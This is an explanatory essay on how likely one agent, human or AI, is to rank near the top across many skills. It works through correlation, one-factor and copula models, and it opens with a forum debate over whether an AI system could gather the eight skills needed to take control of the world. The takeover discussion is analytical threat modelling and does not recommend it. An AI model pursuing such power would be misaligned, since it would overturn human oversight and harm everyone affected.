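# How likely one agent is to outperform most workers across many skills

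## The question and the argument behind it

People who forecast AI sometimes ask how likely a single agent is to outperform nearly all workers at many different skills. An agent here is one person or one AI system, and the same agent is judged on every task. An agent may excel at a few kinds of work and be mediocre at the rest. Whether an AI system will have that uneven profile matters a good deal when estimating what it could do without help.

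Discussions of the subject tend to merge three questions: how many people meet the standard, whether a given AI system meets it, and whether that system also outperforms other AI systems. Answering one doesn't answer the others. For example, an AI system could rank near the top in eight demanding fields when no living person does, and still be worse than another AI system in half of them.

### Where the argument comes from

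A short version of the argument for doubt appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, in the comments on *The bullseye framework*, an essay by the pseudonymous blogger titotal. *titotal on AI risk scepticism* (Grilo, 2024) collects titotal's essays with their summaries. In the summary of *The bullseye framework*, titotal argues that an AI system is unlikely to be able to conquer the world, at least soon, because the task is hard, the system will have mental flaws, and clumsy early attempts will put people on guard.

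In the comments, titotal expected developers to fix the flaws that hurt a system in its main job and leave the rest, just as the chess champion Bobby Fischer's belief in conspiracies didn't harm his chess. Since no system's main job would be conquering the planet, titotal expected systems to be especially flawed at it. A critic answered that developers might well train a system in most of the skills needed for conquest, including strategic planning, getting people to do what the system wants, controlling physical systems, cybersecurity, research into powerful new technologies, engineering, running large organisations, and communicating with people and other AI systems. The critic argued that companies would pay for all of these, and that taking control of people has far more in common with running a multinational corporation than playing chess has with holding sound beliefs about conspiracies.

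Another reader, the proponent of what may be called the rarity argument, replied that people also train in all these abilities and yet no single person trains as a specialist in every one. Spread over several comments, the reasoning comes to this:

1. To take control of the world, a single agent would have to be close to the best in all eight areas, ranked against people and AI systems together.
2. General ability helps a person in every area, yet the chance of finding one person who outperforms 99.9% of workers in each is astronomically low, because people specialise.
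3. AI systems resemble people in this respect. They share a basic architecture as people share a biology, and more computing power and data raise their performance broadly, as a higher IQ does for a person. The top performers in each area will still be specialised systems.
4. A single AI system is therefore extremely unlikely to outperform 99.9% of human and AI workers in every area.
5. A single AI system is therefore extremely unlikely to take control of the world.

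The claim about takeover can be separated from the rest. A reader might think an agent could seize power with a narrower set of talents, or that even all eight would not be enough, and still want to know whether the fourth statement is true.

The argument depends mostly on AI systems resembling people, because otherwise the rarity of people who excel at many skills has no bearing on machines. This premise also comes close to assuming the conclusion, since if specialised systems will be the best in each area, a general system cannot be. Even so, a general system could be worse than a specialised system in every area and still outperform 99.9% of the workforce.

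### The statistical terms

A *base rate* is how often something occurs in a given population, used as a starting estimate for a new case. If 2 of every 100 applicants to a flying school become pilots, 2% is a sensible first guess for the next applicant. It is a poor guess for someone who has flown gliders for ten years, because that person is not a typical applicant. The rarity argument applies a base rate for people to AI systems, and much of the dispute is about whether AI systems belong to that population.

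An agent's *percentile* is the percentage of a population that the agent outperforms. A translator at the 90th percentile is better than 90 of every 100 translators, and one at the 99.9th is better than 999 of every 1,000.

The *standard deviation* measures how widely scores spread around their average. Suppose the men in a town average 175 centimetres in height, with a standard deviation of 7. A man of 189 centimetres is two standard deviations above the average. When scores follow a bell curve, standard deviations can be converted into percentiles. The top 10% begins about 1.3 standard deviations above the average, and the top 0.1% about 3.1. On an IQ scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the top 0.1% starts near 146.

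*Correlation* measures how strongly being good at one task goes with being good at another, across a population. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 means a perfect one. If marks in mathematics and physics correlate at 0.6, pupils who score two standard deviations above average in mathematics will score, on average, only 1.2 standard deviations above average in physics.

The phrase "across a population" matters in that definition because a correlation can depend on which population is measured. In a primary school, taller children tend to read better, because height and reading ability both increase with age. Among children born in the same month, the link nearly disappears. Both correlations are correct for their own populations. Similarly, a correlation across AI systems of very different sizes and dates can be much weaker among systems of similar size and date.

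A *general factor* is one underlying quantity that accounts for much of the shared variation in scores on many tasks. For example, a pupil's general ability might be one standard deviation above average, which raises both her vocabulary and arithmetic scores. A gift for languages might add half a standard deviation to her vocabulary score alone, and a weakness with numbers might take almost a full standard deviation off her arithmetic score alone. Statisticians infer a general factor from correlations between scores, so finding one in a population does not by itself establish its cause.

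### Two replies and a concession

The critic first replied that skills improve together far more in general-purpose AI systems than in people. The critic's example was OpenAI's language model GPT-4, which was better than its predecessor, GPT-3, at almost everything, apart from tasks that neither model could do or that GPT-3 already did perfectly. A person typically improves from one year to the next in only one or a few fields, depending on where they put their effort.

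In response, the proponent compared the two models to one person at ages ten and twenty. Nearly every ability grows over that decade, yet adults specialise. On this view, the broad gain from one generation of models to the next reflects something like growing up, and frontier systems will differ in their strengths as adults do. The proponent also noted that GPT-4 was still far from outperforming 99.9% of workers in the eight areas. That was a fair point about GPT-4, but it is little evidence of what later models will be unable to do.

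Both sides were partly right, because improvement and rank are different quantities. A new model can beat the old one at every task and still rank at the 99th percentile of workers in one occupation and the 20th in another. The broad improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 shows that the general part of performance can rise a lot in a single step, but it doesn't show how much a system's rank among workers varies from task to task.

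The critic also challenged the analogy itself, arguing that IQ and AI scale are different underlying factors and that even an unspecialised system might, given time, far surpass the most intelligent and most specialised people. People's general ability varies within a limited range. If it follows a bell curve, only about one person in 8 billion would be more than 6.3 standard deviations above average. That range does not limit what developers can achieve by adding computing power or improving their algorithms.

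If a system's average standing across tasks were three standard deviations above the mean for workers, and its standing on individual tasks varied around that average with a standard deviation of one, it would reach the 99.9th percentile of workers on a little under half of its tasks. If the average rose to six and the variation stayed the same, it would fall short of that percentile on fewer than one task in 500. A system with a high enough average can therefore keep its relative weaknesses and still reach the 99.9th percentile on every task. Whether the average does rise like that, and whether the variation stays the same as it does, are empirical questions that no analogy with people can settle.

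*A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) raises a similar doubt about reasoning from people to machines. It reviews social-science and statistical arguments for generality and stresses their limits when the entities are not human. The paper then argues against general systems, partly on grounds of security and auditability, so it deals mainly with what developers should build. If its caution is right, human statistics are weak evidence about whether AI systems will be general or specialised.

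The critic asked the proponent which outcome was so improbable: an AI system vastly better than all humans in these areas, or one vastly better than all humans and all other AI systems. The proponent meant the second and agreed that unspecialised systems might overtake the best human specialists, a concession that changes the argument's scope. The proponent had already said they were quite open to a single future system being better than all humans at any task.

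So the rarity argument, as its proponent understood it, is compatible with an AI system that outperforms every person at everything. Suppose ten such systems exist and different ones lead in different areas. Each would meet the standard against people in all eight areas, even though none of them would be the best in all eight.

The reason for counting AI systems among the competition is a view about how power affects the risk of takeover. Grilo reads another of titotal's essays, about rival AI systems fighting one another, as arguing that this risk depends more on differences in power than on the absolute amount of power, so takeover by a few agents stays very difficult unless power becomes highly concentrated. Assessing that risk therefore requires comparing an agent with other AI systems as well as with people. For an employer wondering whether one system could do the work of a whole department,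 the relevant comparison is with people.

### The choices that fix the question

Two people can agree on every fact and still give wildly different probabilities, because "outperforms most workers across many skills" leaves several things unsaid.

The threshold is the most visible of them, and it changed during the exchange. The proponent spoke first of being close to the best, then of beating 99.9% of workers, and later of beating the vast majority of agents. In an occupation with a million workers, 1,000 people rank above the 99.9th percentile, so an agent who only just reaches it may be far from the best. The top 10% of that occupation is 100,000 people.

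Adding a task to the list can lower the share of agents who pass every task but can't raise it. The number of tasks depends partly on how finely someone divides them. "Controlling physical systems" might be one task or fifty, from flying a drone to running a chemical plant. Some of the areas also overlap, since running a large organisation draws heavily on planning and communication, and eight overlapping areas are an easier test than eight unrelated ones.

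The probability also depends on whether the agent must pass all the tasks or only most of them. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of passing each of eight tasks, independently of the others. Its chance of passing all eight is 43%, but its chance of passing at least seven is 81%, and at least six, 96%. If the agent must pass all of them, one weak area is enough for it to fail. That standard is appropriate if the agent needs every skill and has no way to work around a gap, but too strict if it can hire someone, buy a tool or choose a plan that avoids the weakness.

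The reference population, meaning the people or systems the agent is ranked against, can matter as much as the threshold. Suppose one adult in 200 works in cybersecurity, and each of these workers is better at it than every adult who does not. The top 0.1% of all adults is then the top 20% of cybersecurity workers. Reaching it takes the skill of a good professional, while reaching the top 0.1% of cybersecurity workers takes extraordinary skill. For some of the eight areas, it is also unclear who the workers are. Few people have the job title "strategic planner", for example, but many do some planning.

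Including AI systems in the reference population also makes it unclear how to count copies. Suppose a developer runs ten million copies of one model alongside a billion human workers. The copies make up about 1% of the combined pool and tie with one another, so no copy can outperform 99.9% of the pool, however capable the model is. Counting each model once avoids this problem.

The question also depends on what counts as one agent. titotal compares general AI systems to triathletes, who would lose a relay against a team made up of the world's best swimmer, cyclist and runner. In one of the essays that Grilo lists, titotal suggests that advanced AI may consist of many specialised modules joined together. titotal finds this partly reassuring, since such a system might turn out disunified or badly lopsided. But the assembled system may still score high on every task, even though no single module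 would.

Finally, a forecast may be about one agent named in advance or about whether at least one of many agents meets the standard. If a fraction *p* of agents meets it and *N* agents are drawn independently, the chance that at least one qualifies is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is one in a million, a group of a million agents has a 63% chance of including at least one that qualifies. The proponent spoke of the probability of *finding* a single human who meets the standard, and that probability depends on how many people one searches. The formula needs care with AI systems because they may not be independent draws. A million copies of one model are closer to one draw than to a million, and successive models from the same developer share much of their design and training data.

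## The chance for an agent drawn from the human population

The quickest estimate treats the agent as a person picked at random and assumes that passing one task doesn't change the chance of passing another. If a fraction *p* of people pass the threshold on each task, the joint top rate, meaning the share of people who pass all *k* tasks, is *p*^*k*.

For the top 0.1% in eight areas, *p* is 0.001 and the joint top rate is 10⁻²⁴. The expected number of such people among 8 billion is 8 × 10⁻¹⁵, or about one person per 125 trillion planets as populous as Earth. For the top 10% in eight areas, the joint top rate is 10⁻⁸, which corresponds to about 80 people alive today.

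Suppose instead that each person holds the same rank on every task. The same people then rank highest on every task, and the joint top rate is *p*, however many tasks there are. For the top 0.1%, that is 8 million people. No pattern of skills can push the rate higher, because anyone who passes all eight tasks is also among the fraction *p* who pass any given task. Going from complete independence to perfect correlation raises the joint top rate by a factor of 10²¹, with the same threshold and eight tasks.

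The joint top rate can also fall below *p*^*k* if skills are negatively correlated. This can happen when skills compete for the same training hours, since someone outstanding at one may be worse than average at the others. The rarity argument's appeal to specialisation is partly a claim that skills compete in this way. But the argument's proponent granted in the comments on *The bullseye framework* that general ability helps in every area, so testing the claim requires a model in which skills are partly correlated.

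### One shared factor

The usual model splits each skill into a shared part and a part specific to the task. Write *G* for the shared part, the general factor, and *E*ⱼ for the part that belongs to task *j* alone. Then

Skill *j* = √ρ · *G* + √(1 − ρ) · *E*ⱼ

where ρ is a number between 0 and 1. *G* and all the *E*'s are independent of one another, and each follows a standard normal distribution, which is a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

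The square roots keep every skill on that same scale. When independent quantities are added, so are their variances (the squares of their standard deviations). Here the two variances are ρ and 1 − ρ, which sum to 1. Any two skills share only the *G* term, so their correlation is √ρ × √ρ = ρ. With ρ = 0.5, both weights are about 0.71. A person whose *G* is 2, higher than about 98% of people, then averages 1.41 across all skills, and their skills vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.71.

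The one-factor model doesn't depend on any theory of how minds work. Vasicek (2002), in *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value*, an article about bank lending, points out that normal variables with equal correlations have the one-factor form without any extra assumption. Anyone who assumes bell curves and equal positive correlations has therefore accepted the model, whatever they believe about general intelligence. The shared factor can be as ordinary as the average of a control group. When researchers compare several treatments with one control group, each comparison subtracts the same control average, so the comparisons correlate. Ivanchenko and Yamnenko (2026), in *Dunnett's and Tukey's procedures under mixed model covariance structures*, write those comparisons in the same form, and with equal sample sizes their *G* is the control average on a standard scale.

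The next ingredient is the threshold. On the skill scale it is a number *t*, about 1.28 for the top 10% and 3.09 for the top 0.1%. Take a person whose general factor has the value *g*. They pass task *j* if √ρ · *g* + √(1 − ρ) · *E*ⱼ is at least *t*, so *E*ⱼ has to be at least (*t* − √ρ · *g*)/√(1 − ρ). Because a bell curve is symmetrical, the chance of that is

Φ((√ρ · *g* − *t*)/√(1 − ρ))

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*.

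Across the whole population, someone who passes one task is more likely to pass another, so the separate chances can't simply be multiplied. This correlation comes entirely from *G*. Learning that someone is an excellent engineer raises an observer's estimate of their planning ability because it suggests that their *G* is high. If the observer already knows their *G*, learning about their engineering doesn't change the estimate. Among people with the same *G*, only the *E*'s vary from task to task, and they are independent, so the chance of passing all *k* tasks is the chance of passing one raised to the power *k*.

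For the top 10%, eight tasks and ρ = 0.5, this gives the following chances:

| General factor *g* | Passes one given task | Passes all eight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5% | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| 1 | 21% | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 2 | 57% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 88% | 37% |
| 4 | 98.6% | 89% |

The joint top rate is the average of the right-hand column over the whole population, with each value of *g* weighted by how common it is:

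Joint top rate = ∫ [Φ((√ρ · *g* − *t*)/√(1 − ρ))]^*k* · φ(*g*) d*g*

Here φ(*g*) is the height of the bell curve at *g*, and the integral runs over every possible value of *g*. People at *g* = 4 nearly always pass all eight tasks, but only about 3 people in 100,000 have a *g* that high or higher. People at *g* = 1 are common but almost never pass all eight. The average *g* among people who pass all eight is about 2.8.

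Statisticians have studied this integral since at least the 1950s. Lord (1957), in *Evaluating the Multivariate Normal Integral Over a Rectangular Region*, put it into a form that is easy to calculate when the correlations come from a single common factor. Ruben, in *An Asymptotic Expansion for a Class of Multivariate Normal Integrals*, studied the probability needed here, that several equally correlated normal variables all reach a given cut-off, and listed factor analysis and the design of psychological tests among its uses.

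### Eight skills at once

Evaluating the integral numerically for eight tasks gives the joint top rates below. These rates follow from the model and use no measured data.

| | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% on all eight | 10⁻⁸ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.4 × 10⁻³ | 2.0 × 10⁻² | 0.1 |
| Top 0.1% on all eight | 10⁻²⁴ | 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ |
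| Expected number of people in the top 0.1% on all eight, among 8 billion | 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ | about 3 | about 1,400 | about 250,000 | 8 million |

Even a modest correlation between skills greatly raises the joint top rate. At ρ = 0.3, being good at one skill only weakly predicts being good at another, yet the joint top rate for the top 0.1% is more than 10¹⁴ times what it would be if the skills were independent.

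Whether "astronomically low" is a fair description depends on whether the proponent means the chance that a randomly chosen person qualifies or the chance that anyone does. At ρ = 0.3, a randomly chosen person has about one chance in 2.8 billion of being in the top 0.1% on all eight tasks, and few people would object to calling that astronomically low. But the proponent was talking about finding such a person. With about three expected among 8 billion people, the chance that at least one exists is roughly 95%. At ρ = 0.5, there would be about 1,400. That is still only one person in about 6 million, but many selection processes pick out rarer people, such as serving heads of government.

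As a claim about whether any such person exists, the proponent's claim holds in this model only if the correlation between skills is low. The expected number of such people reaches one at a correlation of about 0.28. Only data on how strongly human skills correlate can show which column is closest to the truth.

Measuring the correlation accurately matters much more at the stricter threshold. Raising ρ from 0.3 to 0.5 increases the joint top rate about ninefold for the top 10% and about 470-fold for the top 0.1%. At ρ = 0.4, the expected number of people in the top 0.1% on all eight is about 100. A difference of only 0.1 in the estimated correlation could therefore change this number by a factor of 14 or more.

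These counts come from ranking everyone alive against everyone else, which is an easier test than the rarity argument's comparison with workers in each field. They also scale with the population, so 3 billion workers would include about one person who qualifies at ρ = 0.3. The counts do not apply to AI systems, which are not drawn from the human population.

Correlation matters so much because each task that someone passes is evidence of a high *G*. Suppose again that ρ is 0.5. A randomly chosen person has a 10% chance of being in the top 10% on a first task, but a 32% chance on a second if they passed the first, and a 78% chance on an eighth if they passed the previous seven. For the top 0.1%, the chance rises from 0.1% to about 5% after one success and about 60% after seven. *p*^*k* treats the tasks as independent, which would keep the chance at 0.1% throughout, so it greatly underestimates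 the chance of passing them all.

On any one task, exactly a tenth of people are in the top tenth, whatever the correlation ρ is, so a higher correlation only concentrates those places among fewer people. Palaisti (2026), in *Portfolio-Size Constraints on Default Correlation*, proves that in this model the probability of passing every task rises strictly with ρ for any threshold, as long as there are at least two tasks.

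The ρ in the formula is the correlation between underlying scores, which is easy to confuse with the correlation between yes-or-no records of whether each person is in the top group on each task. The yes-or-no correlation is much lower. When ρ = 0.5, it is about 0.25 for the top 10% and about 0.05 for the top 0.1%. A researcher who used 0.05 as ρ would conclude that almost no one excels at everything, when the model with the correct ρ gives 1,400 such people.

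A single average correlation can also be misleading, because skills may depend on *G* to different degrees. *The Numerical Evaluation of Certain Multivariate Normal Integrals* (Curnow and Dunnett, 1962) covers the case in which each task has its own weight on the common factor. The calculation is still one integral over *g*, except that the chances multiplied inside it differ from task to task.

Suppose that seven of the eight skills correlate with one another at 0.5 and the eighth is unrelated to all of them. The expected number of people in the top 0.1% on all eight falls from about 1,400 to about 2. The average correlation across all pairs is still 0.375, but if every pair correlated at exactly 0.375, the number would be about 46. One unrelated skill can therefore reduce the number more than weakening all the correlations would. It would help to know whether one of the rarity argument's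 eight areas, perhaps getting people to do what one wants, has little to do with the rest.

Passing a high threshold is also much easier than being the single best. In a simulation reported in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, the correlation between two skills had to be about 0.92 before the best of 193 people at one had an even chance of being the best at the other. In larger groups it has to be higher still. Different fields would therefore usually have different world champions even if the underlying skills were strongly correlated, so the fact that they do is weak evidence that the skills are unrelated.

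### Longer lists

If performance on each task is independent, dividing the same work into more tasks sharply lowers the joint top rate, because each extra task multiplies it by *p* again. The rate falls much less when a shared factor affects performance on all the tasks.

The joint top rate has an exact formula when the threshold is the average, so that half of all people pass each task, and ρ is 0.5. A person's chance of passing one task is then Φ(*g*), which is their percentile on the general factor written as a fraction. These fractions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, since as many people are between the 10th and 20th percentiles as between the 80th and 90th. The joint top rate is therefore the average of *u*^*k* for *u* spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is 1/(*k* + 1). Palaisti uses this result to check numerical calculations.

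The chance that a randomly chosen person is above average at all eight tasks is one in 9, compared with one in 256 if skills were independent. For a hundred tasks, it is one in 101, compared with about one in 10³⁰. If skills were really correlated like this, a town of a few thousand people would have dozens who are above average at all hundred tasks.

For other positive correlations, the chance again declines far more slowly than under independence. *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex* (2020) gives bounds on the chance of being above average at everything. When ρ is more than one half, this chance shrinks roughly in proportion to *k*^(1 − 1/ρ). At ρ = 0.8 the exponent is −¼, so making the list of skills sixteen times as long roughly halves the chance. Palaisti finds that the chance eventually declines with the same exponent at every fixed threshold and every correlation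 between 0 and 1.

"Eventually" can be a long way off when the threshold is strict. For ρ = 0.5 the exponent is −1, so doubling a very long list would come close to halving the joint top rate. Over lists of ordinary length, the rate for the top 10% falls faster than that:

| Tasks on the list | Top 10% on all of them, ρ = 0.5 | Same, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 3.2% | 1% |
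| 4 | 0.91% | 0.01% |
| 8 | 0.24% | 10⁻⁸ |
| 16 | 0.067% | 10⁻¹⁶ |

Each of the last three doublings of the number of tasks cuts the share by a factor of about 3.7. Palaisti's approximation includes a further term that explains the faster fall. For thresholds above the average, this term lowers the rate, and it shrinks so slowly relative to the main term that it still matters for lists of any realistic length. Even so, going from eight tasks to sixteen cuts the share by a factor of less than four, compared with 100 million under independence. The finer division of tasks is a real objection to a claim that some agent excels at "everything", but a much weaker one than simple multiplication suggests.

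### Passing on most tasks

The one-factor model also gives the share of people who pass at least seven of eight tasks, or at least six. Among people with the same *G*, the tasks behave like independent tosses of a biased coin, so the chance of passing exactly *m* out of *k* comes from the ordinary formula for coin tosses. Averaging over *G* then gives the share of the population. Vasicek (1991), in *Limiting Loan Loss Probability Distribution*, attaches a memo of 1987 that derives this formula for the number of loans that fail in a bank's portfolio. Applied to eight tasks at ρ = 0.5, it gives:

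| | All eight | At least seven | At least six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in the top 10% | 0.24% | 0.81% | 1.8% |
| Expected number in the top 0.1%, among 8 billion | about 1,400 | about 8,800 | about 37,000 |

Allowing people to miss the threshold in up to two of the eight areas raises the share who qualify about sevenfold when the threshold is the top 10%, and about 27-fold when it is the top 0.1%. Many of the people the strict rule excludes are outstanding in most areas and fell just short in one or two. A forecast about an agent that excels in all eight areas is therefore much more fragile than one about an agent that excels in most of them.

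With very many tasks the answer becomes a short formula. Write π(*g*) for the chance that a person with general factor *g* passes any one task. Given hundreds of tasks, their lucky and unlucky ones largely cancel out, and the fraction they pass settles close to π(*g*), just as the share of heads settles close to one half over many tosses of a fair coin. Their general factor alone then determines what fraction they pass, and a higher *g* always means a larger fraction. Asking who passes at least a fraction *x* of the tasks amounts to asking whose *g* is high enough for π(*g*) to reach *x*. Solving Φ((√ρ · *g* − *t*)/√(1 − ρ)) = *x* for *g* gives the cut-off, and the share of people above it is

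1 − Φ((*t* + √(1 − ρ) · Φ⁻¹(*x*))/√ρ)

where Φ⁻¹(*x*) is the point on a standard normal distribution with a fraction *x* below it. For the top 10%, the formula gives these shares of the population:

| Passes on at least | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| half of the tasks | 1.0% | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| nine tenths of the tasks | 0.0009% | 0.1% | 1.9% |
| 99% of the tasks | 0.0000002% | 0.002% | 0.5% |

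At ρ = 0.5, about one person in 28 would be in the top 10% on at least half of all tasks, about one in 1,000 on at least nine tenths of them and about one in 57,000 on at least 99%. The share falls by a much larger factor between half of the tasks and nearly all of them than between one task and half. The correlation also matters more for nearly all tasks than for half. The share at ρ = 0.8 is about eight times the share at ρ = 0.3 for half of the tasks, but about 2,200 times as large for nine tenths.

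If passing a task means being in the top 0.1%, then at ρ = 0.5 about 50,000 of 8 billion people would pass at least half of the tasks and about 60 would pass at least nine tenths. The expected number who would pass 99% is below 0.1. Even at this correlation, then, we would expect no living person to be in the top 0.1% on practically all of a long and varied list of tasks. This is the strongest case for the rarity argument within the model.

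Ranking in the top 10% on nine tenths of a very long list of tasks is harder than doing so on every task in a short list. In the model, 0.24% of people are in the top 10% on all eight of eight tasks, but only 0.1% are in the top 10% on nine tenths of a very long list. The difference comes from luck, which matters more on a short list. Someone with an 80% chance of reaching the top 10% on each task will reach it on all eight about one time in six. Over a thousand tasks, the same person will reach it on close to 800, which is short of the 900 required.

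The many-task formula comes from credit risk, where a bank wants to know how likely a large part of its loans is to default together. In Vasicek's model, a borrower defaults if the value of its assets falls below what it owes, and borrowers' asset values are correlated because they all depend on the state of the economy. Loans correspond to tasks, default to passing a threshold, and the economy to *G*. Kupiec, in *A Generalized Single Factor Model of Portfolio Credit Risk*, credits the model to Vasicek, Finger, Schönbucher, Gordy and others.

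Vasicek also worked out how the fraction of defaults is distributed, and his results carry over to people and tasks. As ρ approaches 0, everyone passes about the same fraction of tasks, *p*. As ρ approaches 1, a fraction *p* of people pass every task and the rest pass none. The average fraction passed is *p* at every correlation. The distribution has a single peak when ρ is below one half and is U-shaped when ρ is above it. A population with very highly correlated skills would therefore contain many people who are in the top group on nearly everything, many more who are almost never in it, and relatively few in the middle.

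The distribution also has a long upper tail. In one of Vasicek's examples, 1% of loans default on average and ρ is 0.4. A bank that wants only a 0.1% chance of losses exceeding its capital then needs enough capital to cover 11 standard deviations of loss, compared with about 3 if losses were normally distributed. If skills followed the same distribution, people would be in the top 1% on an average of 1% of tasks, but one person in a thousand would be in the top 1% on at least about 31%.

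The formula requires many tasks, but they don't have to be equally important. Vasicek shows that it still holds when the loans differ in size, as long as a few large ones don't dominate the total. A forecaster could likewise weight each task by its economic value or by how much a particular plan relies on it. For shorter lists, Vasicek suggests replacing ρ with ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*, where *n* is the number of equally weighted items. With eight tasks and ρ = 0.5, this gives a 1.1% chance of reaching the top 10% on at least three quarters of them, while the exact answer is 1.8%. The correction is rough for a list this short, but the exact formula is easy enough to use instead.

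Real tasks won't all correlate equally, but Vasicek's own test of that problem is mildly encouraging. He simulated losses on an actual bank portfolio of 479 loans with widely varying sizes, maturities and default probabilities, using fourteen common factors instead of the formula's one. The one-factor curve still fitted the upper tail of the losses reasonably well. This is evidence that one factor can sometimes stand in for fourteen, but the simulation generated the borrowers' asset returns from a factor model, so it didn't test whether the extremes of human skill follow one.

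## How the estimate changes with the assumptions

The one-factor table assumes that skill levels follow bell curves, that all skills are equally correlated with each other, and that the agent is drawn from the human population. It also gives the chance for one agent at a time. Changing any of these conditions can change the estimate by orders of magnitude.

### Normal tails

The model treats skills as jointly normal. This assumes that each skill follows a bell curve, and it also fixes how often people who are extreme at one skill are extreme at another.

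People who are extreme on a predictor are seldom as extreme on the thing it predicts. Lewis (2015), in *Why the tails come apart*, gives an example from basketball. NBA players average about 6 feet 7 inches, and height clearly helps, yet many thousands of American men taller than that don't play in the NBA.

*Why the tails come apart* explains this with a toy model in which wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and the two are independent. Ten people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence, and about 500 are three above. The ten are probably unremarkable in conscientiousness, and it would be surprising if even one of them were two standard deviations above average. About 11 of the 500 will be. Someone three above in intelligence and two above in conscientiousness ends up richer than someone four above in intelligence and average in conscientiousness,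 so the richest person probably comes from the 500.

*Tail dependence* is the chance that an agent who is extreme on one skill is also extreme on another, in the limit as the threshold for "extreme" rises. For jointly normal skills, it is zero at every correlation below 1. With a correlation of 0.5, a person in the top 0.1% on one skill has a 5% chance of being in the top 0.1% on another. For the top one in a million, the chance is under 0.5%.

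The chance that one person is the best at both skills also falls as the group grows. In simulations in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, with a correlation of 0.25, the same person came top on both skills 58% of the time in groups of two, 18% in groups of ten and 11% in groups of twenty. These figures are 1.2, 1.8 and 2.2 times the 1/*n* chance that luck alone would give in a group of *n*, so the advantage over luck keeps growing even as the chance falls towards zero. This suggests that the page is wrong to put the eventual chance at 1/*n*.

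Other models keep the bell curves and the correlations but make extreme scores on different skills more likely to occur together. A *copula* is the part of a joint distribution that describes how ranks on different skills go together, regardless of the shape of each skill's distribution. The one-factor model uses the normal copula, and the usual alternative is the *t copula*. The t copula comes from drawing correlated normal scores for each person, then dividing all of that person's scores by a single positive random number. A small divisor pushes all the scores away from the average at once. The degrees of freedom control how much the divisor varies from person to person and, as the textbook chapter *Copulas* notes, determine the amount of tail dependence.

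Frahm, Junker and Schmidt (2005), in *Estimating the tail-dependence coefficient*, give the formula for two skills with correlation ρ and ν degrees of freedom:

Tail dependence = 2 · P(*T* > √(ν + 1) · √((1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)))

Here *T* follows a t-distribution with ν + 1 degrees of freedom, which resembles a bell curve with heavier tails. With ρ = 0.5 and ν = 4, *T* has to exceed 1.29. The chance of that is about 0.127, so the tail dependence is about 0.25. With ν = 10, the tail dependence would be only 0.08, and as ν grows without limit, the t copula approaches the normal one.

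The two copulas give these chances of passing a threshold on a second skill, for someone who has passed it on the first, when ρ = 0.5:

| Threshold on both skills | Normal copula | t copula, ν = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 32% | 38% |
| Top 1% | 13% | 29% |
| Top 0.1% | 5% | 26% |
| Top one in a million | 0.4% | 25% |

With eight tasks and the same correlation in both cases, the gap is much wider at strict thresholds. The share of people in the top 10% on all eight roughly doubles, from 0.24% to about 0.5%. Among 8 billion people, the expected number in the top 0.1% on all eight rises from about 1,400 to about 175,000.

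However, the t copula may describe skill poorly. It is symmetrical, so it produces as many people who are terrible at everything as people who are brilliant at everything. It also links uncorrelated skills. With ν = 4 and ρ = 0, the tail dependence is still 0.08, because a person with a small divisor is likely to be extreme at most skills, whether good or bad at each.

*Why the tails sometimes don't come apart* proposes that tail dependence arises among people because success in one field makes success in the next easier. It uses Arnold Schwarzenegger as its example: bodybuilding titles led to film roles, and fame from films helped him become governor of California. The essay is weak support. LessWrong rejected it under a rule against text written with language models, and its examples concern public success, which fame can bring more easily than it can bring skill. It also compares its counts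 only with independence, estimating that about 50 people are at the top of two unrelated fields when independence predicts about one. Jointly normal skills with a correlation of 0.2 to 0.3 would produce a surplus of about that size with no tail dependence.

The two copulas are hard to distinguish at the top 0.1% with ordinary data. In a sample of 5,000 people, only five are in the top 0.1% on the first skill. On average, the normal copula predicts that 0.3 of them will also be in the top 0.1% on the second, and the t copula predicts 1.3. A researcher would find nobody in the top 0.1% on both skills about three times in four under the normal copula and about one time in five under the t copula, so finding nobody is only weak evidence for the normal copula. The top 10% contains far more people, but a count there isn't conclusive either. A normal copula with a correlation of 0.59 would give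 the same 38% at the top 10% as the t copula, but it predicts 9% at the top 0.1%, not 26%.

Researchers can instead fit a copula to the whole sample and extend it to the extremes, but the result depends heavily on which copula they choose. Frahm and colleagues generated data with no tail dependence and fitted a t copula to them. Even with 5,000 observations, the estimates averaged about 0.17, when the correct value was zero. At that sample size they varied by only about 0.02 from one sample to the next, so the method would have looked precise despite the error.

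Another test used a mixture of two normal groups, one with a higher average and a much stronger correlation. Such a mixture always has zero tail dependence. Yet a plot of 2,000 points from it looked much like one from a model with a tail dependence of 0.64, and the estimates from the two were nearly the same at every threshold. This matters for the rarity argument because tail dependence is defined in the limit of ever-higher thresholds, and the top 0.1% is far short of that limit. A population can therefore have zero tail dependence and still contain many people in the top 0.1% on several skills.

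Studying exceptional people directly doesn't solve the problem, because selection distorts correlations. One reader of *Why the tails come apart* built a tool that draws points with a correlation of about 0.29. If the user keeps only the points in the top right corner, the correlation drops sharply and is often negative. Another reader gave the example of schools that admit pupils with similar total scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test. Within such a school, pupils who are better at mathematics tend to be worse at the verbal part, even though the two go together among pupils generally. Similarly, someone who looked only at leading specialists could conclude that people who are better at one skill tend to be worse at others, when the opposite is true across the whole population.

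### Equal correlations

Real skills probably come in clusters. The rarity argument's eight areas might split into a technical cluster (cybersecurity, research, engineering and controlling physical systems) and an organisational one (planning, persuasion, running organisations and communication). Suppose that skills correlate at 0.7 within a cluster and at 0.3 between clusters. The one-factor model then needs an extra term, *C*, for each cluster:

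Skill = √0.3 · *G* + √0.4 · *C* + √0.3 · *E*

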